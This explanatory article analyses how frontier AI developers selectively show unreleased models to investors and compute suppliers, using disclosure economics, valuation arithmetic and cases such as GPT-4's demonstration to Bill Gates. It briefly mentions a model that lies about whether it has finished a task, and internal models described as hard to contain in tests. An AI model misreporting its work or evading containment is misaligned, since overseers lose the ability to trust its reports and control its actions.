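# Selective disclosure of unreleased AI capability to investors and compute suppliers

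## What unreleased capability is, and who gets to see it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Two of the best-known developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both need other companies to commit enormous amounts of money and computing hardware years before the returns come in. Showing an unreleased model to a few people at those companies can help win these commitments, but developers also have several reasons to hide it from everyone else.

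Unreleased capability is something a developer's internal model can do that none of the developer's publicly available models can. Because the comparison is only with the developer's own models, a secret Anthropic model that merely matches what OpenAI already sells may still count. A publicly announced model can also have unreleased capabilities. When OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026, it reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

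Selective disclosure means telling or showing chosen outsiders something material while withholding it from the public. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. A private demonstration shows an unreleased model to chosen outsiders, either live, in a recording or through temporary access. The informed group is everyone outside the developer who has seen or heard of an unreleased capability. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside the company, for example for AI research. Restricted access is use of a model by vetted organisations before, or instead of, general release.

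### What an outsider can learn

The least an outsider can learn is that a model exists. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", apparently stronger than its top model, Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily and that the company had no plans to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) guessed that Anthropic might be withholding the model because it was good mainly at internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up rivals. An investor would value the company differently depending on which reason was true.

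Knowing what an unreleased model can do is valuable, and it doesn't always require access to the model. Mills (2026) recalled in *Scoop*, an Axios article on employees' fears about unreleased models, that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research model. Anyone who can check the proof knows that Anthropic has a model able to help produce one. But they can't tell from it how many attempts failed first, what those attempts cost, or whether the same model can process a thousand invoices without a mistake.

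Another kind of information is how the developer made the model, including the data, design, training methods and amount of computing. Rivals would value this recipe highly. Some published figures relate to it without revealing it. Pretraining loss, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a competitor can infer from a low figure that the recipe is good but learn little about what is in it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders tended to assume. That might alarm a compute supplier (a cloud provider, data-center owner or chip maker that provides the hardware for training and running models), but McCandlish's colleague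 Jared Kaplan added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training stages use so much of it.

The hardest thing to learn is how much a model speeds up its developer's own research. It may also matter most to a long-term investor, since it bears on models that don't exist yet. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed regular public figures on the subject, including the share of AI research that AI performs. Such figures probably can't settle the matter. The evaluation group METR had high-level access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*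 (2026), and much of the confidential evidence it saw still had several plausible readings. An investor who gets only a short slide presentation is in a much worse position to judge. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

### Why internal models run ahead

A model may stay unreleased while safety tests run, or because of what they find. Anthropic put its Claude Mythos Preview model into internal use on 24 February 2026 and decided against general release. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that the main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and added in a footnote that the company's own safety policy did not require the decision. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its head of product management for research told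 Fortune that the company now had more confidence in its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Anthropic had also described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said it was working on efficiency before any general release. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* treated this as another obstacle to the launch. Fable 5 came out at twice the price of the standard version of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most advanced model. Outsiders can't easily tell how much danger and cost each contribute to a decision to hold back a model, and calling it too dangerous to release is more flattering to the company than calling it too expensive to run. Anyone who hears about the danger in a sales meeting could ask for the cost per task to help judge whether expense is also a reason.

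Developers also fear copying. In distillation, a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale, while critics regard distillation as a standard part of AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Rivals can't collect answers from a model that has no outside users. Competition also discourages disclosure more generally. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published some internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026, he conceded that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged publication worthwhile for the sake of shared safety standards. However, competition also encourages release, because an unreleased model earns no subscription revenue.

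Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. A government can also widen the gap between what a lab has and what the public can use. In mid-2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

### How large the gap is, and how anyone knows

More than two dozen sources told Mills in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. They called these models "far more powerful" than the public ones, which doesn't quantify the gap, and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. This evidence is graded "reported from unnamed sources" because readers must rely on a journalist to vouch for people they cannot question. But there were many sources, and neither company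 disputed the gap in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Ten days later Anthropic supplied one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve under his own name and title, co-founder and chief science officer. The evidence is therefore "documented", meaning that an identifiable person or body has published the fact and can be held to it. The charts include three unreleased models. 凤凰网 listed their scores, shown below, which use Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks into one number.

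| Model | Month in 2026 | Public? | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | yes | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | no | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | no | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | no | 0.225 | 186.3 |

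The gap in November was therefore 6.9 points, which Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compared to the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. It is also more than twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Anthropic also chose the tests, so the scores may not be neutral. A commenter under Lifland's post noticed that the company had elsewhere given Mythos 5.2 a score of about 177, which suggests that the weighting changes between documents, so differences are meaningful only between scores from the same chart.

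No document cited here gives the length of time that 6.9 points represents, so it has to be inferred from known facts and an assumption. Fable 5.2 falls between Anthropic's internal models of August and September, so in November the public received roughly what the company had two or three months before. Looking forward, the estimate is slightly longer. Anthropic's internal models gained 4.5 points between September and November, and assuming the public models improve at the same pace, they would need about three months to reach 186.3.

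A similar estimate is possible from OpenAI's numbers. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote with a colleague at METR, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, the difference of 0.029 represents about ten weeks of progress. This could well be an underestimate, because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and error. According to 凤凰网's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses but capability scores 15 points apart.

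The public waited fifteen weeks for a model of the Mythos class, counting from first internal use to general release. All of this suggests a gap of two to four months between internal use and release at the end of 2026. A gap of that length matters more than it would have in 2024, because the scores in the table are rising by around two points a month.

The gap between internal and released models may change. Mills's sources described a debate about keeping future frontier models internal permanently. If that happened, the gap would grow by a month every month. However, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which slows internal progress.

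### Who may be shown a model

The table sets out the plausible audience. Its last column lists what a recipient's position makes possible, and most of it is inferred.

| Recipient | What it can give | What it could do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Existing investors | More money, consent to new terms | Buy more shares, or time a sale |
| Prospective investors | New money, and a price that others follow | Decline, then back a rival or advise one |
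| Cloud providers and data-center owners | Capacity, early delivery dates, credit | Build ahead of demand; adjust their own AI products |
| Chip makers | A place in the production queue, sometimes investment | Plan future chips; favour the likely winner |
| Lenders and underwriters | Loans; the sale of shares to the public | Reprice debt; steer other clients |
| Early customers | Revenue, test results, a public endorsement | Get ahead of their own competitors |
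| Governments | Contracts, security help, permission to sell | Restrict the model; use it for defence or intelligence |

One company often appears in several rows. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and offered it to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The partners included three cloud providers (Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft), the leading AI chip maker (Nvidia) and a bank (JPMorganChase). These arrangements are documented, but it would be an inference to say that anything the partners' security engineers saw reached the colleagues who negotiate chip deliveries or loans. Restricting how partners use a model doesn't stop an engineer from telling a colleague how good it is. Preventing that takes a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the recipient to pass on or misuse confidential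 information.

Evidence about showings to investors is more limited. *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (Riley, 2026) covers a report that the company privately showed investors a device, rather than a model, before its stock-market listing. Elon Musk denied the report, so outsiders have two conflicting accounts.

Investors' other holdings matter too. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mentions Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Owning both is not improper, but anyone in that position who saw one company's unreleased model would learn something about the value of the other stake and would find it hard to disregard.

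### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a private company creates new shares and sells them to investors. One of them, the lead, usually negotiates the price with the company, and the two sign a short, mostly non-binding term sheet. The lead then checks the company's accounts, contracts and technology (due diligence). Lawyers draft the final documents, other investors join on the lead's terms, and the company receives the money. A private demonstration can come before the term sheet, to attract interest, or during due diligence, when the investor is in a stronger position to ask for tests.

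The share price in a funding round determines how much of the company new investors get. If they agree that a company is worth $90 billion before the round and put in $10 billion, the company is worth $100 billion with the new money included (its post-money valuation), and they own 10%. If a demonstration convinces them that the company was already worth $140 billion, the same $10 billion buys only 6.7%. The existing owners, including employees with shares, keep the difference, so they have a direct interest in how impressive the demonstration looks.

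A developer can keep the informed group small by showing the model only to the one or two firms leading a funding round, because other investors follow their lead. For example, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported in September 2026 that two venture capital firms, Index and Lightspeed, were leading the talks. If the startup had shown its technology only to those two, every other investor in the round would have been relying on their judgement.

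To list on a stock market, a US company files a registration statement, the S-1, and banks acting as underwriters sell its shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially by early June 2026 and has since listed on Nasdaq. An investor in a private company may wait months for a chance to sell, but once the shares trade on an exchange, a person with private knowledge can trade on it the same morning.

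### How a long-term compute contract works

A developer that needs a hundred thousand chips in two years has to arrange for them well in advance, because someone must first find a site, secure electricity, build the data center and reserve chips from a manufacturer with a long queue. In a long-term compute contract, the developer promises to pay for a fixed amount of capacity over several years, commonly whether or not it uses it, and the supplier promises to have that capacity running by certain dates. The supplier often borrows to build, and its lenders treat the developer's promise to pay as part of their security.

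In a hypothetical deal, a supplier spends $6 billion on a data center, and a developer agrees to pay $2 billion a year for five years. Leaving aside electricity and interest, the supplier breaks even at the end of year three. If the developer runs out of money after year two, the supplier is $2 billion short and must rent a building full of ageing chips to somebody else at the market price at that time. So the supplier wants to know whether the developer will still be paying in year four. It can learn little about that from the developer's current public model and somewhat more from an unreleased one, if it can believe what it sees.

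The developer can also reassure a supplier by paying in advance, offering shares, or getting a guarantee from a richer partner. A supplier may invest in the developer, which then spends much of the money on that supplier's hardware. Chip makers often sell to the cloud provider that serves the developer, rather than to the developer itself. They still decide whose order ships first when chips are scarce, so the developer has a reason to impress them directly.

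## Deciding what to show and what to withhold

Anything that would impress an investor or a chip maker would probably interest a competitor too. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, but they modeled inventors, salesmen and listed companies. Applying their models to AI developers is an inference, and some of the assumptions fit badly.

### Selling what the buyer hasn't seen

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) described a paradox in the market for information. Buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. The paradox would disappear if the seller could keep control over how the information is used. Arrow thought the law could provide only partial control, because using an idea productively reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to their next job.

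The paradox applies well to a developer's training recipe. A cloud provider that trains its own models could listen to the recipe, turn down the deal and use what it heard. The paradox is much weaker for the capability itself. An investor who watches a model prove a theorem doesn't get the model, and still has to buy shares to profit from it. The investor might use the knowledge in other ways, such as by backing a rival, but the developer hasn't given away what it is selling. So it can show what a model does at much less risk than it can explain how the model works.

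### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number, even with no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them.

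Grossman assumed that the seller knows the quality of what it sells, can describe it for free, and makes only claims that anyone can check afterwards at no cost. Under those conditions, an investor should assume the worst about a developer that shows nothing, and every developer with anything good to show would show it. But some claims can't be checked. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because it isn't clear what "best" means. "Our next model is a step change" can't be checked for the same reason. A developer also may not know how good its model is, since it can take months to find out what a new model is good for.

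Milgrom's result also depends on the buyer knowing when the salesman is holding something back. In another version of his model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest, which seems closer to a pitch meeting. A developer might run a hundred benchmarks and present eight, and an investor who doesn't know about the other ninety-two can't treat their omission as a bad sign.

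Grossman considered warranties for qualities that are hard to check. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can guarantee it against breakdowns instead of making claims about its construction. A developer could likewise promise investors extra shares if the model they saw doesn't reach customers by a certain date. A developer that believed its own demonstration would expect this promise to cost little, so an investor could learn something from a refusal to make it.

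### When disclosure has a cost

Sellers stop disclosing everything once disclosure costs them something. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983 to show this. A firm knows its own value, x, and can either reveal it truthfully at a fixed cost, c, or stay silent. Investors pay what the firm is worth if it speaks, and the average value of silent firms if it doesn't. The firm speaks only if its value is above a threshold, T, which satisfies

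T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The left side is the value of a firm exactly at the threshold, minus the cost of disclosure. It equals the right side, the average value of the firms below the threshold, which is what investors pay for a firm that doesn't disclose.

Suppose that firms' values are spread evenly between $400 billion and $600 billion. If disclosure costs $15 billion, only firms worth more than $430 billion disclose, and investors pay $415 billion for a silent firm. If it costs $50 billion, the threshold rises to $500 billion, and at $100 billion or more no firm discloses. Investors can no longer assume that a silent firm has the worst possible news, because some reasonably good firms also find disclosure too expensive.

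Smith notes that the model is often criticized for assuming a fixed cost of disclosure. A developer six months ahead of its rivals has much more to lose from a leak than one two weeks ahead. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) drops this assumption and lets the cost rise with the amount of private information. If the same is true in AI, the developers with the most to show may also have the strongest reasons to withhold it.

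According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia later showed that the threshold for disclosure also falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more harm. A benchmark score is fairly precise, but an estimate of how much a model speeds up its developer's research is not, as METR found at Anthropic. An investor should therefore expect to hear less about research speedup, and shouldn't be too suspicious when a developer doesn't disclose it.

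### When competitors are listening

Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, modelled a firm that can convince outsiders of its private knowledge only through signals that also help its competitors. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, summarise how this works in a capital market. The firm publishes part of what it knows, which lets investors infer how much more it knows and lets the firm raise money on better terms. The disclosure also makes competitors more likely to succeed with their own innovations.

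In that model the firm discloses publicly, so it always suffers the harm of informing its rivals. An AI developer can show a model in private and suffers that harm only if someone talks, which is why the probability of a leak matters so much in the calculation below. But the developer can't keep everything about a funding round private. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm whose competitor also sees the financing contract. Suppose a developer's valuation jumps from $400 billion to $600 billion a few months after its last round, with no new product. Its rivals would guess that investors had seen something, even if nobody leaked it.

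Gertner and colleagues found that firms with good news and firms with bad news often choose the same financing, so outsiders learn nothing from the choice. Economists call this pooling. Investors pay roughly the right price on average across all firms, so strong firms lose by pooling what weak ones gain. That leaves the effect on competitors. If informing them lowers profits on average, firms as a group do better by pooling. However, this result averages over good and bad news, so it may be of little help to a developer that already knows it has an exceptional model and urgently needs money.

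Informing a competitor also isn't obviously harmful. Smith distinguishes news that discourages rivals from news that encourages them. If a firm reveals that it has made great technical progress, rivals may decide to produce less, so the firm gains twice by disclosing. If it reveals that demand for everyone's product is strong, rivals produce more. News of a powerful unreleased model could have either effect. A small lab might give up on frontier models, but the large labs would learn that a result they had doubted is achievable, which would help them raise money to pursue it. The second effect is probably larger at present, because the large labs are unlikely to drop out.

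### Revealing part of an idea

Anton and Yao offered a partial solution to Arrow's paradox. In their model, a seller has technical knowledge that raises a buyer's chance of developing a successful product. Two competing buyers can both freely use whatever the seller discloses. The seller gives both of them part of the knowledge for free, and they infer how much is left and bid for the exclusive right to the rest.

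For this to work, the seller must also put money at risk (a bond). Suppose each buyer has a 20% chance of success alone, the seller's full knowledge would raise that to 60%, and a buyer who is the only one to succeed earns $10 billion. If both succeed, competition wipes out the profit. The seller can afford to pay the winning bidder $1 billion if that bidder earns nothing. Under Anton and Yao's formulas, the seller gives away enough knowledge to bring both buyers to 40% and expects to earn $2 billion from the rest. A seller who can risk only $500 million must prove more by disclosure, because a bluffer has less to fear from a smaller bond. That seller gives away enough to bring both buyers to 50% and expects to earn $1 billion.

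Most of this set-up doesn't match a funding round, because the developer keeps its model and uses it, the investors usually don't build models themselves, and the law gives trade secrets at least some protection. It better matches talks with a cloud provider that is also a rival. But the bond probably plays the same role in both cases. Advance payments to a supplier can serve as a bond without revealing anything about the model to a competitor, and so can founders' refusal to sell any of their own shares. Since existing owners gain from an inflated valuation, as the previous section explained, an investor has good reason to ask for a bond before asking for more secrets.

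### A break-even calculation

A developer wants to raise $30 billion. Investors who haven't seen its new model would accept a post-money valuation of $400 billion, which would give them 7.5% of the company. If the company is really worth $600 billion, that stake is worth $45 billion. A fully convincing demonstration would raise the valuation to $600 billion, and the investors would get 5%, worth the $30 billion they paid. The demonstration would therefore save the existing owners $15 billion.

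In general, if R is the amount raised, V the company's true value and P the valuation without a demonstration, both post-money, the saving is

R × (V/P − 1)

Now suppose a leak would cost the company $50 billion because rivals would catch up sooner. The expected cost of showing the model is the chance of a leak multiplied by $50 billion, which is $15 billion when the chance is 30%. If the chance is below 30%, the developer should show the model. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

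| Change | Saving | Cost of a leak | Showing pays if the chance of a leak is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | $50 billion | 30% |
| The company raises only $10 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | 10% |
| The demonstration raises the valuation only to $500 billion | $9 billion | $50 billion | 18% |
| The company is really worth $450 billion | $3.75 billion | $50 billion | 7.5% |
| The demonstration also wins chip deliveries worth $5 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | 40% |
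| A leak would reveal the recipe | $15 billion | $150 billion | 10% |
| The model comes out next month anyway | $15 billion | $10 billion | 100% (always worth showing) |

The amount raised matters a great deal because a higher valuation saves the existing owners money only on the part of the company they sell. Even if a demonstration adds $200 billion to the valuation, they are selling only a few percent of the company, while a leak damages all of it. New investors would bear 5% of the loss, which raises the first break-even figure to just under 32%. The owners may have other uses for a high valuation, such as hiring people with shares or borrowing against them, but these would have to be worth billions to change the answer much.

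The probability in the calculation is the chance of a leak that the demonstration adds. If employees were likely to leak the information anyway, the developer risks less by showing the model. A later section covers how likely recipients are to leak.

Waiting until release is often better than staying silent forever. If the gap between internal use and release is only two to four months, the developer could raise $5 billion now at the low valuation and the other $25 billion after the public has seen the model. At the same two valuations, selling $5 billion of shares too cheaply costs the owners $2.5 billion rather than $15 billion. A demonstration would then save only $2.5 billion, so it is worth it only if the chance of a leak costing $50 billion is below 5%. A developer that must sign a $30 billion chip order this month can't wait. Private demonstrations therefore make most sense for companies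 that need a lot of money quickly, as several frontier developers do.

The valuation without a demonstration also depends on how investors interpret silence. In the earlier case, the company could be worth anything from $400 billion to $600 billion with equal probability. If investors expect every developer to stay silent, they will value a silent one at $500 billion, and even a company worth $600 billion saves only $6 billion by showing its model. A 12% chance of a leak that costs $50 billion is then enough to keep every developer silent. In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure had to reach $100 billion to have that effect, because his firm cares about the price of all its shares, not just those it is selling. So an investor in a private AI company should be slower to read silence as bad news than the standard theory suggests.

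### Scores, outputs, research gains and methods

A developer can show some of what it has and withhold the rest. It can reveal benchmark scores, examples of the model's work, evidence that the model speeds up research, or the methods behind it. The table ranks these by how much a competitor would gain from a leak. The dollar figures are invented, and the last two columns show the saving minus the expected cost of a leak.

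| What the developer shows | What a competitor could learn | Saving | Cost of a leak | Net gain, 10% chance of a leak | Net gain, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Roughly how far ahead the developer is | $6 billion | $5 billion | $5.5 billion | $5 billion |
| A few chosen outputs | Which hard tasks are now possible | $9 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| Evidence of faster research | How the developer works, and how soon it may pull further ahead | $13 billion | $40 billion | $9 billion | $5 billion |
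| Methods | How to build a similar model | $15 billion | $200 billion | −$5 billion | −$25 billion |

Taken alone, the evidence of faster research is worth showing if the chance of a leak is no more than 32.5%. But above about 13%, the developer does better by showing only the outputs. The break-even calculation only compares an item with showing nothing, so the developer still has to compare it with items that would do less harm if leaked.

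Developers show benchmark scores first because scores give a rival almost nothing to build with. Developers can also easily choose which scores to report, and outsiders have difficulty reproducing them. Sample outputs can be more persuasive, particularly if the recipient can check them, as with a proof or a working program. Ten outputs are of little use to a rival, but thousands could serve as training data for distillation. Temporary access to the model carries the same risk.

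It is hard to decide how much to disclose about research gains. Claiming that a model has doubled the pace of research reveals no more than a benchmark score does, but nobody should believe the claim without evidence such as experiment logs, staff time and comparisons between training runs. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest that the company considers this kind of evidence almost as sensitive as its methods. A developer could show the logs to an independent evaluator and give investors only the conclusion, but the investors would then need to trust the evaluator.

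Developers should almost never disclose their methods in a pitch. Investors mostly want to know whether the developer can repeat its results, and a description of the method is useful only to those who can judge it, which few can. The people best able to judge it usually work for a competitor or advise one. If an investor insists on seeing the method, the developer should probably offer a different kind of assurance, such as a record of predictions it wrote down before each training run.

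### One recipient or many

If each firm that sees the model has an independent 3% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 26% with ten firms and 31% with twelve. With a break-even of 30%, the developer could show the model to eleven firms and still do better than by showing it to nobody. But showing it to fewer could be better still, so each firm should be worth at least what it adds to the expected cost of a leak. In the example above, that is $1.5 billion for the first firm and about $1.1 billion for the tenth. A lead investor whose price everyone follows is easily worth that much, but a tenth investor who would have followed the lead anyway is not.

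The usual argument for showing more recipients is that they will compete. A lone investor who has seen the model can offer a low price and hope that the developer won't risk showing anyone else. In an extension of their economic model, Anton and Yao have the seller first approach a single buyer who has all the bargaining power. The seller still earns as much as by informing both buyers at the start, because it can threaten to disclose publicly and let them compete. A threat to approach the second buyer privately is weaker, because the second would pay less when the first already has part of the knowledge.

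That last problem applies to cloud providers that build their own models, since each would pay less for a technique that the other already knows. It hardly applies to ordinary investors, because a share in the developer is worth no less to a second investor after the first has seen a demonstration. A developer can therefore start with one investor and approach a second if the offer is poor. It should tell the first investor this, and avoid agreeing to a long period of exclusive negotiation after the demonstration.

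With suppliers, the developer must also decide who inside the supplier gets to watch. The finance team needs the reassurance, but the research team is the one that could use what it sees. A chip maker's engineers may need to know how a future model will use memory, but not how good its answers are.

### Why failed tests stay private

Now suppose the developer has bad news, and investors would pay $400 billion for a company worth $300 billion. If it raises $30 billion, the new investors receive 7.5% of the company, which is worth $22.5 billion, and the existing owners gain $7.5 billion by saying nothing. In Grossman's model this wouldn't work, because investors would ask why the company was silent. But that result depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information, and here investors may not know.

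Smith credits Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that if outsiders are unsure whether a firm has any news, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has none. Suppose developers pass or fail a safety test with equal probability. A company is worth $600 billion if its model passes and $400 billion if it fails, and investors think there is a 50% chance that it has finished the test. Companies that pass will say so. Of the silent companies, two-thirds are untested and one-third have failed, so investors pay the average, about $467 billion. A company that failed therefore raises its valuation by $67 billion by staying quiet. If it raises $30 billion, its owners gain about $4.3 billion at the new investors' expense. An honest company that hasn't run the test is valued at $33 billion less than it should be.

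The more certain investors are that the company has run the test, the less it can gain by staying silent. At 90% certainty they would pay only $418 billion for a silent company, and at 100% they would pay $400 billion. An investor should therefore ask which tests the developer has run, on which version of the model and on what dates, before asking for the results. The developer may refuse to answer, but a refusal is harder to explain away than never having raised the subject.

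Failed safety tests are especially easy to hide. Outsiders rarely know that a test took place, and a developer can change the model, run the test again and report only the pass. The result may also be ambiguous, which gives staff an honest reason to wait for more data. Outsiders can't distinguish this from waiting until the money has arrived. Disclosing a failure could bring in regulators and lawyers as well as lower the company's valuation. But not every failure lowers the valuation. A model that is alarmingly good at breaking into computers might attract investors, whereas one that lies about whether it has finished a task is less useful, so the developer has little to gain from disclosing that failure.

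Theory probably exaggerates how much companies conceal. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that models like these can't explain how often this happens. The possible reasons he gives include a reputation for being forthcoming and the fear of lawsuits. Both apply to AI developers, which return to the same investors and suppliers repeatedly, whereas Grossman deliberately assumed that the buyer and seller would never meet again. The incentive to be candid should be weakest in a company about to run out of money, because it may not survive to benefit from its reputation.

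A firm may also withhold very good news. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which the better a firm's news is, the more likely another party is to take an action that harms the firm. In some outcomes, the firm discloses only moderately good news. A developer could have a similar reason to withhold if a government might restrict a very powerful AI model, and the export controls of mid-2026 showed that this risk is real. The developer might then tell investors that its next model is a solid improvement but leave out the ability most likely to get it banned.

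## Giving a private demonstration and judging what it proves

The table lists six formats for showing an unreleased model, starting with the one viewers can check least. Viewers can usually check more only if the developer reveals more. The exception is a test by an outside evaluator, who can examine the model closely and give viewers only a verdict.

| Format | What it can prove | What it gives away | How it can mislead |
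|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | That the developer will put a claim in writing | Scores, in a file that anyone can forward | Selected benchmarks, unusual settings, tests that resemble the training data |
| Recording | That the model did the task at least once | Which hard tasks are possible, again in a file | Cuts, retakes, sped-up footage |
| Live session run by staff | That the system works today, and how fast | Whatever the viewers remember | Rehearsed prompts, hidden helpers |
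| The viewer's own tasks | Roughly how often the model succeeds on tasks of that kind | The model's weak spots | Hidden helpers, tasks that the public model could also do |
| Temporary access | Reliability over days of ordinary work | Many outputs, and a chance to misuse the model | Expensive settings that customers will never get |
| Test by an outside evaluator | Performance on tests that the developer hasn't seen | A lot to the evaluator, little to the investor | Narrow scope, redactions, an evaluator that depends on the developer |

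Viewers can verify almost nothing on a slide during a meeting, though a written score leaves a record that they can use in a later dispute. A description may also fail to persuade a compute supplier, as happened when OpenAI pitched Microsoft in 2017. OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI", according to court documents covered by GeekWire. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and balked. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead, as TechCentral.ie reported, even though Elon Musk was telling people that a breakthrough was close. Microsoft didn't invest until 2019.

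Recordings suit long tasks, because few investors would watch two days of programming live. The viewer should ask for the complete log and the number of takes.

A live session rules out editing, but staff have normally chosen and rehearsed the prompts. The first question in UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a checklist for investors, is therefore whether the company can give a live, unscripted demonstration on inputs the investor supplies on the spot. Investors need tasks whose answers they can check, preferably ones they have already tried on the developer's public model. Otherwise, an investor who hasn't used a chatbot for six months may be impressed by a feature that is already on sale. Pasting in a confidential contract also discloses it to the developer.

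Temporary access lets the viewer find out how the model fails in ordinary use. Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, was questioning GPT-4 in July 2022, eight months before its release. He recalls this in a book introduction included in the Templeton Foundation's *Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI*. A board member, however, is closer to an insider than to an investor hearing a pitch. For outsiders, the developer could allow access only on its own premises, cap the number of queries and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, all of which make the outputs less useful for distillation.

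An outside evaluator can see logs and failures that no investor will see. The investor should ask who paid for the test, who set its scope and what the developer removed from the report. Some evaluators now work inside the developers, which a later section covers.

### GPT-4 at Bill Gates's house

The best-documented private demonstration of a frontier model took place in 2022. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Bill Gates recalls that in the middle of that year he challenged OpenAI to train a model to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a US test of college-level biology for high-school students. He chose biology because the exam calls for critical thinking as well as facts. He expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years, but it took a few months. Gates watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. It then answered six open-ended questions, and an outside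 expert gave it a 5, the highest possible score.

Other accounts confirm the event but differ on details. Gates dates it to September. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, give the date as 24 August and write that Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher and former biology Olympiad medalist, graded the multiple-choice answers. Both accounts could be right about the grading if Voss marked the multiple-choice part and the outside expert marked the rest. The choice of marker matters little for multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, but it matters a lot for open-ended answers, and an employee of the developer is a poor choice to mark those.

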